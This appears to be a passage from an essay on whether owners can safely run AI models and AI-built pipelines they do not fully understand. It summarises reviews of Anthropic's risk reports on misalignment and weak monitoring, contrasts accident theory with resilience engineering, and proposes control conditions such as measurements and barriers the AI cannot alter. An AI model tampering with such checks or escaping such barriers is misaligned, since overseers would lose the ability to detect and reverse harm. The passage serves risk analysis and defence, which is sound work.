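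In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July 2026. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence had suggested.

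The review was fairly light. It relied only on the internal version of Anthropic's report, and the company could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. The finding still matters to the argument. If limited capability is what keeps the risk low, the record so far is weak evidence that monitoring, containment and rollback will work on the next model, just as good performance in a lightly loaded database is weak evidence that its retry limits work.

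METR (2026) similarly found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk from AI that automates research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from models available in mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could help other developers move faster.

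### Accidents and resilience

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and are tightly coupled, so that one failure quickly leads to another. He thought extra safety devices often add complexity, and that society should abandon some technologies, including nuclear power. Resilience engineers such as Woods reply that people prevent many of these accidents by adapting to events that designers did not foresee. They argue that organisations can strengthen this ability by keeping spare capacity, practising, and giving enough authority to the people closest to the problem.

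Hyperscale operators' experience mostly supports the reply, since their systems fail often but engineers nearly always restore them. But the reply depends on having skilled people with time to act, and they have less time when a pipeline changes faster than people can follow.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, extend the idea of resilience to society. They expect AI to be transformative and its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that people and organisations will set the pace of its effects. They urge institutional reform and call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. This fits what cloud operators have learned. No laboratory will prevent every failure, so people outside it need ways to withstand the rest. Resilience works best against harms that leave somebody able to recover, and the laboratory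 remains responsible for harm that outsiders cannot repair.

### What survives for recoverable harm

A harm is recoverable if people can repair it, or fully make up for it, within a time that those affected could reasonably accept. A wrong product recommendation or a few minutes of downtime would usually qualify. For these harms, a strict version of the argument survives. An owner may run an AI-built pipeline that nobody fully understands if:

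- it measures the harm itself, including bad answers that produce no error, and the pipeline's AI cannot alter the measurements;
- it limits both how many people a change can reach and what the system has permission to do;
- it keeps earlier models, data and code for longer than harm usually takes to appear, and practises restoring them;
- it has a way to repair what the system did to other people, as well as the system;
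- it slows down changes when checking falls behind.

Under these conditions, an owner can tolerate imperfect tests and gaps in understanding because it can notice and reverse failures. Engineers still have to understand enough to recognise the harm and choose a repair.

### What survives for unrecoverable harm

Some harms cannot be repaired, such as deaths or the theft of dangerous information that then spreads. Monitoring and rollback help against these harms only if they stop the action before the harm occurs. An error budget makes no sense for such harms, and small risks add up over many runs. If each run independently has a one-in-a-million chance of causing such a harm, 10,000 runs in a year have about a 1% chance of causing at least one.

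An owner can't easily establish such a low risk by testing. By the canary formula, they would need about three million trials without harm to be 95% confident that the risk is below one in a million. The trials would also have to match real use, and the model would have to behave the same way in both.

For unrecoverable harm, the strict version of the argument is therefore much narrower. Before a run begins, the owner needs good evidence that the model lacks either the ability or the access to cause the harm. Evidence about ability expires when a more capable model arrives. To show that the model lacks access, the owner needs independent barriers that the AI cannot change, and people who fully understand those barriers, even if nobody understands the model behind them. If the owner cannot provide either kind of evidence, the argument does not justify the run.
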